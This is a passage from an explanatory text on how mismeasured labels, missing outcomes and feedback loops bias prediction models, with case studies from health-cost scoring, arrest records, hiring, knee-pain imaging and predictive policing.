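A developer who compares the scores with actual costs will find nothing wrong either. In both groups, patients predicted to cost $8,000 go on to cost $8,000, so the score is calibrated for cost, even though those in group B are 43% sicker. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this makes bias from a mismeasured label harder to detect than other kinds of bias.

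### The health-cost study

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this pattern in a commercial score used by hospitals across the United States. Health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The score helps select patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Outsiders can rarely examine how such products work, but these researchers had the scores, inputs, label and patients' later health records.

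The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment in the programme if the model scored them above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their own doctors to consider the programme. The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

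At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 conditions against 3.8). Because a count of diagnoses depends on what doctors diagnose, the researchers also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers estimated that the gap in blood pressure implied a 7.6% difference in mortality and the gap in blood sugar a 30% difference.

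To find out how many people this affected, they simulated a fairer cut-off. They took a White patient just above the line and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (The exact figure depends on treating a count of conditions as a measure of need.)

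The score had looked sound because it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' later care cost $5,147 and White patients' cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Black patients also had slightly higher scores on average, which would have been even more reassuring. But they were considerably sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients, and the difference in scores was too small to reflect this.

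Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point instead to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, to doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and to Black patients' long-standing mistrust of medicine. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. These factors are all part of the social context, but they appear in claims data only as lower costs.

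### What a different label changed

The researchers then trained three models on two thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. One model predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospitalisations), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table shows what share of each outcome came from patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

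| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. Patients in that group then accounted for less of total spending, 12.1% instead of 16.5%, but for almost as much of the avoidable spending, which these programmes might prevent. Even a hospital that cared only about money would have had reason to drop the total-cost label, because the patients ranked highest by a model trained on avoidable cost accounted for more of both avoidable spending and illness.

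Social context affects both alternatives too. A chronic condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so if Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, a model trained to predict chronic conditions will still underestimate their need, though probably by less. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and Visweswaran, 2026) warns that hospitalisation rates can make people who struggle to get care look healthier than they are.

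Need may also be the wrong target. The programme exists to help people, and a hospital that ranks patients by need assumes that the sickest will benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, which their data could not test. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute uses the term "target specification bias" for a mismatch between the intended target and the one a model predicts. Its example is the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, which arose even though the records counted deaths correctly.

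### What has happened to such scores since

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. It also found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores, with a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

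This is the best evidence that changing a label can remove most of a bias without any new statistical technique. However, the test used existing records, so it does not show how many more Black patients later received care. When the paper came out, the researchers were still working unpaid with the manufacturer on a version that hospitals could use.

New York's financial and health regulators responded on the day of publication. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* identifies the product as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro and reports that the regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. In a letter quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, they blamed the reliance on historic spending. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had found its cost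 model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was accurate, but the regulators objected to using predicted cost to decide who gets care, and no degree of accuracy about cost can justify that.

The problem extended beyond one company. A Society of Actuaries review had judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) worked with dozens of healthcare providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators, and concluded that biased algorithms were in use throughout the healthcare system. Their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* sets out a four-step procedure for organisations to find and fix such biases.

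*Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) reports that guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI, which covers how researchers describe clinical prediction models, now require researchers to address fairness. This helps only if they assess fairness against a better measure than the label the model was trained to predict. The original score would have passed an audit against its own label, cost.

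### Arrest and conviction as labels for offending

A hospital can look up whether a patient was sicker than the bill suggested, but courts have no separate record of who offended. Developers therefore train risk scores on new arrests or convictions. There is strong evidence against using arrests as the label for drug and traffic offences, where police largely choose where to look. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research that found police in Seattle concentrated on certain areas and were more likely to arrest Black people who delivered drugs than White people who did.

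Many researchers have considered arrests for violent crimes a safer choice. Police have less discretion over whether to make arrests for them, and the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches the mix that victims describe in surveys. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this with police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The records included offenders whom victims or witnesses described but police never caught, so the researchers could compute the share of known offenders who were arrested.

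| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

The gap is the reverse of the one in World A. Police were less likely to arrest Black offenders, and for robbery their arrest rate was about half as high.

Much of the difference came from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. Pooling the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points because so many of the Black offenders were in Memphis, where police made arrests less often. Detroit had a similar effect on the figures for Michigan. In most of the states,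 police agencies with a larger share of Black offenders tended to have lower arrest rates.

Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into less serious violence when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police after years of mistreatment may be less willing to help them. Differences in how agencies record crimes could also contribute. The records cannot show which explanation is right, which matters to anyone trying to correct the label.

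Suppose two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each commit *n* simple assaults that police know about, and each assault leads to an arrest with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one arrest is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For two assaults, that is 1 − 0.74² = 45% in Memphis and 1 − 0.46² = 79% in Nashville. A model trained on both cities could therefore rate people in Memphis as much safer to release, even though these two behaved identically. The gap is smaller for five assaults each, at 78% and 98%, so arrest as a label is most misleading about people who offend occasionally.

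Differences in arrest rates between types of offence cause a similar problem. Police arrest someone for only about a quarter of the rapes they know about, so a general violence score may underestimate the risk from sex offenders compared with people who commit assaults. Fogliato and colleagues suggest either accounting for these differences or building a separate tool for each type of crime, as some developers have done for violence between partners.

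The data do not support a single correction factor for race. The researchers fitted a statistical model of arrest that included the races of the offender and victim, the weapon, the location and other details. When they shifted the mix of cases, the apparent effect of the offender's race changed size and sometimes direction. White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to face arrest if the victim was White, but for some crimes they were less likely if the victim was Black. A developer who adjusted every score by the average gap would therefore make some errors larger.

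Arrest seems a reasonable label for comparing Black and White people suspected of murder, and perhaps of assault within one city, but it is a poor label for comparing people across cities or types of offence. Even the results that support using arrest cover only crimes that police knew about, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to police in 2019. Some of the arrests were also wrongful.

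Using convictions instead would remove some of the wrongful arrests, but it brings in the decisions of prosecutors, juries and judges. If courts convict only people who offended, the relation from the two districts becomes

recorded conviction rate = offending rate × share of offenders arrested × share of those arrested whom courts convict.

Conviction records supply the left-hand side of the equation, and the right-hand side now has three unknowns. A defendant who cannot afford bail may plead guilty to get home sooner, which would raise the last of these, the share convicted, for poor defendants without any change in their offending. Conviction is a better label than arrest where false arrests are the main worry, but a worse one where courts treat similar cases differently.

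### Labels for good work

An employer's files usually contain past hiring decisions, managers' ratings, and the dates when people joined and left. Each of these records reflects a different part of the workplace, and none was made to measure good work in general.

Past hiring decisions are the easiest to use because every applicant has one, but they don't show how well anyone worked. A model trained on them learns whom earlier managers liked, as the program at St George's did, and the more accurate it becomes, the more closely it repeats their preferences. An employer might reasonably want this if it only wanted to save the managers' time and their past choices had no faults.

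Performance ratings are closer to the true outcome, but they depend on the rater's opinions as well as the work. Suppose managers rate women half a point lower than men for the same work on a five-point scale, and the firm interviews applicants with a predicted rating of at least 4. If the model's inputs reveal sex, even indirectly, a woman will need to be good enough to earn a 4.5 as a man to get an interview. An employer can look for this gap by comparing the ratings of people with the same measured output, such as calls resolved or units assembled. But the comparison is only as reliable as the output measure, which managers can also skew by giving some workers easier calls.

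Length of stay is an objective measure, since payroll records the day someone left and no manager's opinion can change the date. But the date doesn't show why they left. People quit because a bus route closed, a child fell ill or another firm offered more money. If women leave one department twice as fast because its manager bullies them, a model trained on length of stay will give lower scores to women who apply there, and the firm will be treating the manager's behaviour as a fault in the applicants.

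Sometimes an employer does want to predict how long someone will stay in the job. A call centre that spends heavily on training may want people who will remain for a year, just as an insurer may want to know what a patient will cost. Label bias is then not the issue, but the employer still has to ask whether it is right to reject applicants for having a long commute.

The evidence on how much the choice of label matters is much weaker in hiring than in medicine. Obermeyer and colleagues note that race and gender biases affect both employment decisions and supervisors' ratings, but they ran their experiments on patient data. To measure the effect, a hiring team would have to compare labels on its own records.

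### Asking the patient instead of the doctor

So far the remedy has been to replace one administrative record with another. In 2021, researchers from Stanford, Harvard and other institutions tried using patients' own reports instead. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, and standard X-ray readings do not explain the difference. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. If two patients have the same grade and one is in more pain, a doctor may conclude that the extra pain comes from stress or something else outside the knee.

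A developer would normally train a model to reproduce the radiologist's grade. These researchers instead trained a neural network mainly to predict, from the X-ray alone, the pain that each patient reported on a questionnaire. They had 36,369 observations from 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, and held out 1,295 of those people for the final test.

The input matters here as much as the label. Reported pain can reflect anything in a patient's life, including stress, but a model given only an X-ray can learn only the part of the pain that leaves some trace in the image. The model's score therefore should not have explained the racial gap in pain unless something in the knee did.

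Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Among patients given the same grade by radiologists, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Among patients given the same score by the model, the gap was 6.1 points, so the model accounted for 43%. The model also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32% against 16%) and education (30% against 8%). Doctors using the grade had apparently been missing physical problems that were visible in the images.

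Both the better label and a more representative training sample helped. A model trained without Black patients still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while models trained on equally large but diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much on average.

Patients with worse grades are more likely to get a new knee, so the choice of measure could affect who gets surgery. Under a simulated rule that required both severe pain and severe arthritis, replacing the grade with the model's score would double the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify, from 11% to 22%. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit.

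Another reason for caution is that models trained on these X-rays can predict things an X-ray shouldn't show. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health later used the same public collection, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, to train models that could partly predict whether a patient avoided beer (0.73, where guessing gets 0.5) or refried beans (0.63). The models were presumably picking up traces of other things, such as where or how a technician took the image.

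The knee-pain researchers had checked for this kind of shortcut. Their score still predicted pain within racial and income groups, and they found no sign that it depended on image artefacts or on one recruitment site. Those checks make it unlikely that the model relies only on a shortcut, but nobody knows which features of the knee it uses. Both studies also used the same collection of images, so a test at unrelated hospitals would be far more convincing than another analysis of that collection.

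### A procedure for comparing labels

These studies suggest a way to choose a label before committing to one.

1. Write down the decision and the true outcome in ordinary words before looking at the available columns. Ask the people affected whether it is the outcome they care about. Chakradeo and colleagues, who worked with three clinicians and three patients, give the example of scores that track bowel disease in children. Fatigue is a clear priority for patients, and clinicians often ignore it.
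2. List every column that could stand in for that outcome. For each, ask what could change the entry while the person stayed the same.
3. Train one model per label, with the same people, inputs and method, so that any difference comes from the label.
4. Test every model against every label, and compare who ends up above the cut-off. If the models perform about equally well but select different people, the choice of label is deciding who gets help.
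5. Measure the true outcome more directly for a small sample from each group, for instance by having doctors examine patients near the cut-off. Compare people who have the same score.
6. If nobody can measure the true outcome, write down what the label is assumed to miss and vary that assumption. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did this with 25,918 felony arrests, simulating later offending under a range of assumptions about neighbourhoods.

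The direct measurement is the expensive part, but it can be done on a small sample. Suppose the number of chronic conditions has a standard deviation of 3 among patients with the same score, and a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one condition between two groups at the 5% significance level. The usual formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² ÷ 1², or about 140 patients in each group. That is far too few to train a model with 150 inputs, but enough to find out whether the label is as misleading as cost was.

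Training the extra models takes little work once the data are in place. Preparing the data takes more, because someone has to link billing files to medical records and know both well enough to tell a real outcome from an artefact of paperwork. The new models may also do worse on the measure the organisation used to care about, as when the hospital's model found less of the total spending. A manager whose budget depends on that measure will want to know why it got worse.

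The problem is hardest for courts, because nobody can examine a released defendant to find out whether he offended. The closest substitute is a survey that asks people about their own offending, but Fogliato and colleagues point out that these surveys have mostly covered young people in particular places, such as adolescents in Philadelphia and in Maricopa County, Arizona. A court that used those answers to correct a score for a 40-year-old in Memphis would still be relying on an untested assumption, that the answers apply to older people in other places.

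## Accounting for people and events that were never recorded

A better label does not help with people who have no label, such as jailed defendants, rejected applicants and patients who were never tested for a disease. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that pretrial detention prevents anyone from observing the outcomes that pretrial scores are meant to predict, and that the same thing happens wherever institutions screen people in or out.

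These selective labels matter more because judges, doctors and managers don't choose people at random, and often use information that is never recorded. Suppose two defendants each have three earlier arrests. The judge releases one because his sister is in court and promises to drive him to his trial, but jails the other, who came alone. If judges usually decide this way, most of the released defendants with three arrests will turn up for trial, and a model will learn that three arrests are little cause for concern. The sister's promise is an unobserved confounder, an unrecorded fact that affects both the decision and the outcome.

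### How much the missing outcomes could matter

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of those released miss court. If the judges had released everyone, the number missing court could have been anywhere from 140 (14%), if all 300 detained defendants would have attended, to 440 (44%), if none of them would have. Every figure in that range fits the court's records equally well. The range is 30 percentage points wide because judges detained 30% of the defendants, so records of ten times as many defendants would give an equally wide range if judges detained the same share.

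The same arithmetic gives much wider ranges in medicine and hiring, where institutions usually observe a smaller share of people. (All the figures below are hypothetical.)

| Outcome of interest, among 1,000 people | People whose outcome is known | Cases on file | Possible rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant misses court | 700 released | 140 | 14% to 44% |
| Patient is having a heart attack | 100 tested | 20 | 2% to 92% |
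| Applicant would do the job well | 50 hired | 40 | 4% to 99% |

Developers often remove the gap without noticing they have made a choice. If they count untested patients as healthy, they get 2%, the lowest figure possible. If they drop those patients from the data, they get 20%, which is right only if the tested patients were typical.

The uncertainty is smaller when the question is about one particular model. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record showed which decision was right. When the model would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record, so only these cases were uncertain. In the court example, suppose a model would release 650 of the 700 defendants whom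 judges released and 60 of the 300 whom judges detained. If 100 of those 650 missed court, between 100 and 160 of the model's 710 releases would miss court, or 14% to 23%.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

To get a narrower range, somebody has to assume something about the detained defendants. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, express such assumptions as limits on a single number. In the court example,

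rate if judges released everyone = 20% + 30% × *d*,

where 20% is the rate among released defendants, 30% is the share detained, and *d* is how much more often the detained defendants would have missed court than the released ones. With no assumptions, *d* can be anything from −0.2 to 0.8, which gives 14% and 44% again. With more data, a developer would do this separately for each group of defendants with the same inputs.

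The usual assumption is that *d* is zero, which gives 20%. Developers rely on it whenever they train a model on released defendants and apply it to everyone, but it fails if judges act on unrecorded information such as the sister's promise. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the file contains everything relevant. These corrections typically give extra weight to released defendants who resemble detained ones, which is impossible for a certain offence if judges detain everyone charged with it.

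A more cautious developer could assume that detained defendants would have missed court at least as often as released ones, but no more than twice as often. The overall rate is then between 20% and 26%. This assumption fails if judges are very good at spotting people who will flee, or if they detain many people who would have attended. It may be easier to work backwards from the highest rate a county could tolerate. If that is 25%, detained defendants would have to miss court more than about 37% of the time for the overall rate to exceed it, and people who know the court can debate whether that is likely. Rambachan and colleagues did something similar with loan applications to an Australian bank. A credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and they calculated how different the people without loans would have to be for that gap to disappear.

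When cases are assigned to judges at random, researchers can narrow the range without guessing what the judges noticed. Suppose the court randomly assigns 500 of the 1,000 defendants to a lenient judge and the other 500 to a strict one. The lenient judge releases 450, of whom 105 miss court, so the rate for that half is between 21% (105 of 500) and 31% (155 of 500). The strict judge releases 250, of whom 35 miss court, so the range is 7% to 57%. Because the assignment was random, the true rate should be about the same in both halves, which puts it between 21% and 31%.

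This method requires defendants to be assigned to the two judges at random, though the judges can disagree about who is risky. If the lenient judge works the shift that handles minor charges, the two halves are not comparable. The method also fails if the judges influence what defendants do after release, for instance if one explains the court date more clearly. With only 500 defendants each, chance could shift either judge's figures by a few percentage points.

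*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses differences in leniency between judges in a method called contraction. It starts with the people whom the most lenient judge released. A model then "detains" the riskiest of them until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and the developer counts how many of the rest missed court. These outcomes are all known because everyone in the count was released. Contraction can only test policies stricter than the most lenient judge's, so it cannot show a court what would happen if it released more people than any of its judges do now. A trial that randomly shows judges a risk score in some cases also creates useful variation. D'Amour explains how *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) combines the cases with and without the score to get a narrower range than either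 group gives alone.

Sometimes a related outcome is recorded for everyone. A hospital that did not test a patient for a heart attack may still find out whether doctors diagnosed heart damage later. Suppose that the later diagnosis agrees with the test for 95% of tested patients, and that 2% of untested patients get such a diagnosis. If the diagnosis is equally accurate for untested patients, it is wrong for 5% of them. At most 2% were diagnosed without having had a heart attack, so at least 3% had a heart attack that nobody diagnosed. The heart attack rate among untested patients is therefore between 3% and 7%, compared with 0% to 100% without the assumption of equal accuracy. That assumption fails if untested patients also get less care afterwards, because the lack of a diagnosis is then weaker evidence that they had no heart attack.

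De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in some missing labels where experts consistently make the same decision. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes this as assuming a bad outcome for cases that several decision-makers would all reject. That may be reasonable when doctors agree because they share sound medical knowledge, but it would have been harmful at St George's, where the selectors' consistent preferences were the problem.

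Even with more advanced statistics, researchers must choose between a range of estimates and a stronger assumption. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, obtains only ranges when judges see information that is not on file. It obtains a single figure only by assuming that judges see no such information.

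### Patients with thin records

Healthy people have few medical records because they need little care, while people who are poor or new to a country may have few because they cannot get care. A model given only the records cannot easily distinguish the two groups.

The fivefold difference in laboratory days that Rusanov and colleagues found among anaesthesia patients illustrates the first effect. They judged how sick each patient was by the anaesthetist's rating, which draws on an examination as well as the record. The difference remained after they adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and other factors, and the sickest patients also had 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as the healthiest. A quarter of all patients had no laboratory results, and over half had no medication orders. Researchers routinely exclude patients with incomplete records, which leaves them with a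 group sicker than the population they want to study. In one project that Rusanov and colleagues cite, only 59.7% of 122,270 eligible patients had enough data.

*Potential Biases in Machine Learning Algorithms Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Gianfrancesco, Tamang and colleagues, 2018) describes the second effect. Patients who are poor, have psychosocial problems or are immigrants are more likely to divide their care between several institutions. A tool that identifies diabetes by looking for two visits with a diabetes code in one hospital's records will miss someone who went once to each of two hospitals. Poorer patients may also get fewer tests, so the tool may not identify them until their illness is severe. A model trained on such data could underestimate how common the disease is among poor people and overestimate how dangerous it is for them.

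Gianfrancesco and colleagues cite an analysis of electronic records that suggested Hispanic and Latino patients had a lower overall burden of disease than other groups. That could be true, but language barriers or less access to care would produce the same pattern in the records. They also cite a 2017 review in which only 54% of studies that built prediction models from electronic records had accounted for missing data. Combining records from several hospitals would help when a patient's care is split between them, but not when people never see a doctor.

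Even in studies designed to collect outcomes, researchers can lose track of some patients. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 690 scores and checklists that doctors use to diagnose patients or predict how they will do. For 177 of them (26%), the outcome depended on following patients after the first visit. For 70 of those, researchers had to contact at least some patients by telephone or in person, which is harder if a patient has no reliable phone, speaks another language or cannot afford to travel. The developers of the Canadian CT Head Rule, for example, left out patients they could not reach. The review identifies a risk of bias, but it does not measure how many of these tools work less well for poorer patients.

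### What police stop records leave out

Police records have a similar gap. They describe the people whom officers stopped, but not those whom officers saw and ignored. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) argues that this can hide discrimination even when researchers study only how police treated the people they stopped.

In a hypothetical city, officers see 1,000 white people and 1,000 people from racial minorities, and 100 in each group are doing something serious. The officers stop all 200 of those people, and they also stop 200 other minority people for trivial reasons.

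| | White | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| People officers see | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People officers stop | 100 | 300 |
| People on whom officers use force | 20 | 40 |
| **Force per recorded stop** | **20%** | **13%** |
| **Force per person seen** | **2%** | **4%** |

Minority people are twice as likely to experience force, but the stop records make officers look harsher with white people because the 200 trivial stops, which seldom lead to force, lower the rate of force in recorded stops of minority people. Adjusting for age, place and time of day would not necessarily fix this, because the records may not include how suspicious or threatened an officer felt.

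The size of the error depends on the share of stops of minority people that officers would not have made if the person had been white. Knox and colleagues found that stop records alone provide almost no information about this share, so they took it from other research, including a study of how often stops in New York turned up evidence of the suspected crime. The rate was 3.8% for white people and 2.5% for Black people, so 1,000 stops of Black people would turn up evidence in 25 cases. If stops that met the standard applied to white people turn up evidence 3.8% of the time, at most 658 of the 1,000 can have met it (25 ÷ 0.038), which means at least 34% did not.

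Knox and colleagues then reanalysed about five million stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013. The conventional method produced an estimate of 10,000 Black and Hispanic people handcuffed because of their race, while the corrected estimate was about 56,000. The correction also raised the estimated share of force against Black and Hispanic people that was discriminatory from 10% to 39%. In a *Corrigendum* (2026), they reported that their code had used 35% for discriminatory stops of Black people where the article gave 32%, but that this changed the results only slightly.

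These estimates, too, rest on assumptions. One is that officers never stop a white person whom they would have ignored if that person had belonged to a minority. Officers might do so if they suspected a drug deal because a white person looked out of place. Knox and colleagues found similar results after removing stops for suspected drug deals, which makes this worry less serious.

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) object to applying the argument to every later decision. They consider a prosecutor who reads an arrest report and decides whether to bring charges. Even if police discriminated when they made the arrest, a researcher can still find out whether the prosecutor discriminates among the people arrested, by comparing cases that are alike in everything the prosecutor saw except race. The researcher needs all the information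 that influenced the prosecutor, as well as comparable cases of each race. Missing witness statements, for instance, could spoil the comparison.

The two sides mostly measure different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Gaebler and colleagues accept that use of force is a hard case, because the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force. Their method also deliberately leaves out the effect of a biased arrest or a biased report. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) criticizes this kind of approach for ignoring the decision to stop someone. A developer building a charging model could show that prosecutors treated similar files alike, but the model could still pass on the effects of biased arrests.

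How a developer handles people missing from the records can reverse the direction of a model's bias. Rambachan and Roth, in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), consider a model that predicts whether a driver is carrying contraband, which police discover only if they search the car. Suppose officers search 50 of 1,000 white drivers and find contraband on 15, but search 200 of 1,000 Black drivers on weaker suspicion and find it on 30. A model trained only on searched drivers will rate white drivers as riskier (30% against 15%). If the developer uses the same searches but counts unsearched drivers as carrying nothing, the model will rate Black drivers as riskier (3% against 1.5%).

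### When predictions decide what gets recorded next

The gaps described so far came from decisions people made before the model existed. Once an institution acts on a model's scores, a feedback loop can create new gaps.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 11 incidents in one and 10 in the other. Each day a patrol goes to the district with more recorded incidents and records ten more there. After ten days the count is 111 against 10. One extra recorded incident at the start has raised the first district's share of recorded crime from 52% to 92%. Nothing can correct the error, because no patrol visits the second district.

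A less extreme rule does not correct the imbalance either. If police divide ten patrols a day between the districts in proportion to recorded incidents, and each patrol records one incident, the counts after ten days will be about 63 and 58. The first district's share of recorded incidents no longer keeps growing, but on average it stays at an undeserved 52% however long the process continues.

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac took a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that predicted where crimes would happen, and applied it to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They also estimated where people used drugs, based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread widely across the city, but the recorded crimes were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods, and the algorithm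 would have sent police back to those places. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. When the researchers assumed that extra patrols would increase recorded crime by 20% wherever they went, the algorithm assigned a higher risk of crime to the places it had already chosen. The study was a simulation, and PredPol said it did not use its product to predict drug crime.

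In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled the process as drawing coloured balls from an urn. The colour of the ball decides which district police visit, and if they find a crime there, another ball of that colour is added. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, it eventually receives almost every patrol. The researchers' remedy is to count fewer of the incidents found in the district that police visit more. If 80% of patrols go to district A, the program has a 20% chance of keeping each incident found in A and an 80% chance of keeping each one found in B, which cancels out the effect of the extra patrols. This works only if police sometimes visit both districts.

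Residents' crime reports are less vulnerable to the loop, because a victim can call the police wherever the patrols are. But people in some areas are less willing to call. Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova (2021) simulated this using survey data from Bogotá and found that differences in reporting between districts could lead a program to overlook high-crime areas.

Evidence from real deployments is limited. In a randomized trial in Los Angeles, police received maps from an algorithm on some days and from a human analyst on others. P. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler (2018) found no significant difference between the two in the racial mix of people arrested. This counts against the idea that the algorithm made arrests more biased than existing practice. It is weaker evidence about feedback, because the analysts also relied on police records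 and because a trial that switches methods from day to day cannot show the effects of using one method for years. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, a predictive policing company.

A more basic problem may be that the predictions were not very useful. The Markup, a news organization, reported in 2023 that fewer than 1 in 200 of the 23,631 predictions it examined, which PredPol's software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018, matched a crime later reported to police. Los Angeles stopped using the program in 2020, and Santa Cruz, an early customer, banned predictive policing the same year. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned systems that predict whether a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits, but the ban does not generally cover forecasts about places. Interest in such forecasts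 has continued, and in August 2025 the British government announced plans for an AI crime map of England and Wales by 2030.

Medicine and hiring have similar feedback loops that are harder to notice. If a hospital tests only patients with high scores, it will find disease only among them. If an employer interviews only applicants with high scores, it will never learn that it was wrong about the others. The records then appear to support the model because nobody collected the data that could contradict it.

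### Finding out what happened to the others

The most direct remedy is to randomly select some of the people the institution would normally turn away and observe their outcomes. In the heart attack example, doctors tested 100 patients and left 900 untested, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. Suppose the hospital now tests 100 of the 900 at random and finds 5 heart attacks. Allowing for chance, the rate among the 900 is probably between about 2% and 11%, which puts the overall rate between about 3% and 12%. However, 95 of the people tested would turn out not to have needed it. Some of these tests carry risks, so the hospital would need the patients' consent and a good reason to think it was missing cases.

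The same idea is much harder to accept in a court. To learn how detained defendants would have behaved if released, a judge would have to release some of them by lottery, including people the judge considered dangerous, and this would put others at risk. Research on courts therefore relies heavily on differences between judges, which provide some of the same information without a deliberate lottery.

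Exploration takes little patrol time. If police visit the second district on one day in ten and find ten incidents there, the totals after ten days will be about 100 and 20. Dividing each total by the number of visits gives the correct rate of roughly ten incidents per visit in both districts. The first district loses one day's patrol, which it might have needed more. Police also have to record how often they visited each district, because a count of incidents does not include this.

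When an institution has lost touch with people, it can follow up a random sample of them. A team that cannot reach 200 of its 1,000 patients, for example, could choose 50 of the 200 at random and spend its whole budget on finding them, with home visits and interpreters if necessary. It would learn more this way than by sending all 200 another letter, because those who reply will probably be the easiest to find. If it finds only 30 of the 50, those 30 may still differ from the 20 it missed. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* likewise says that detecting bias in diagnosis may take a dedicated and carefully planned study.

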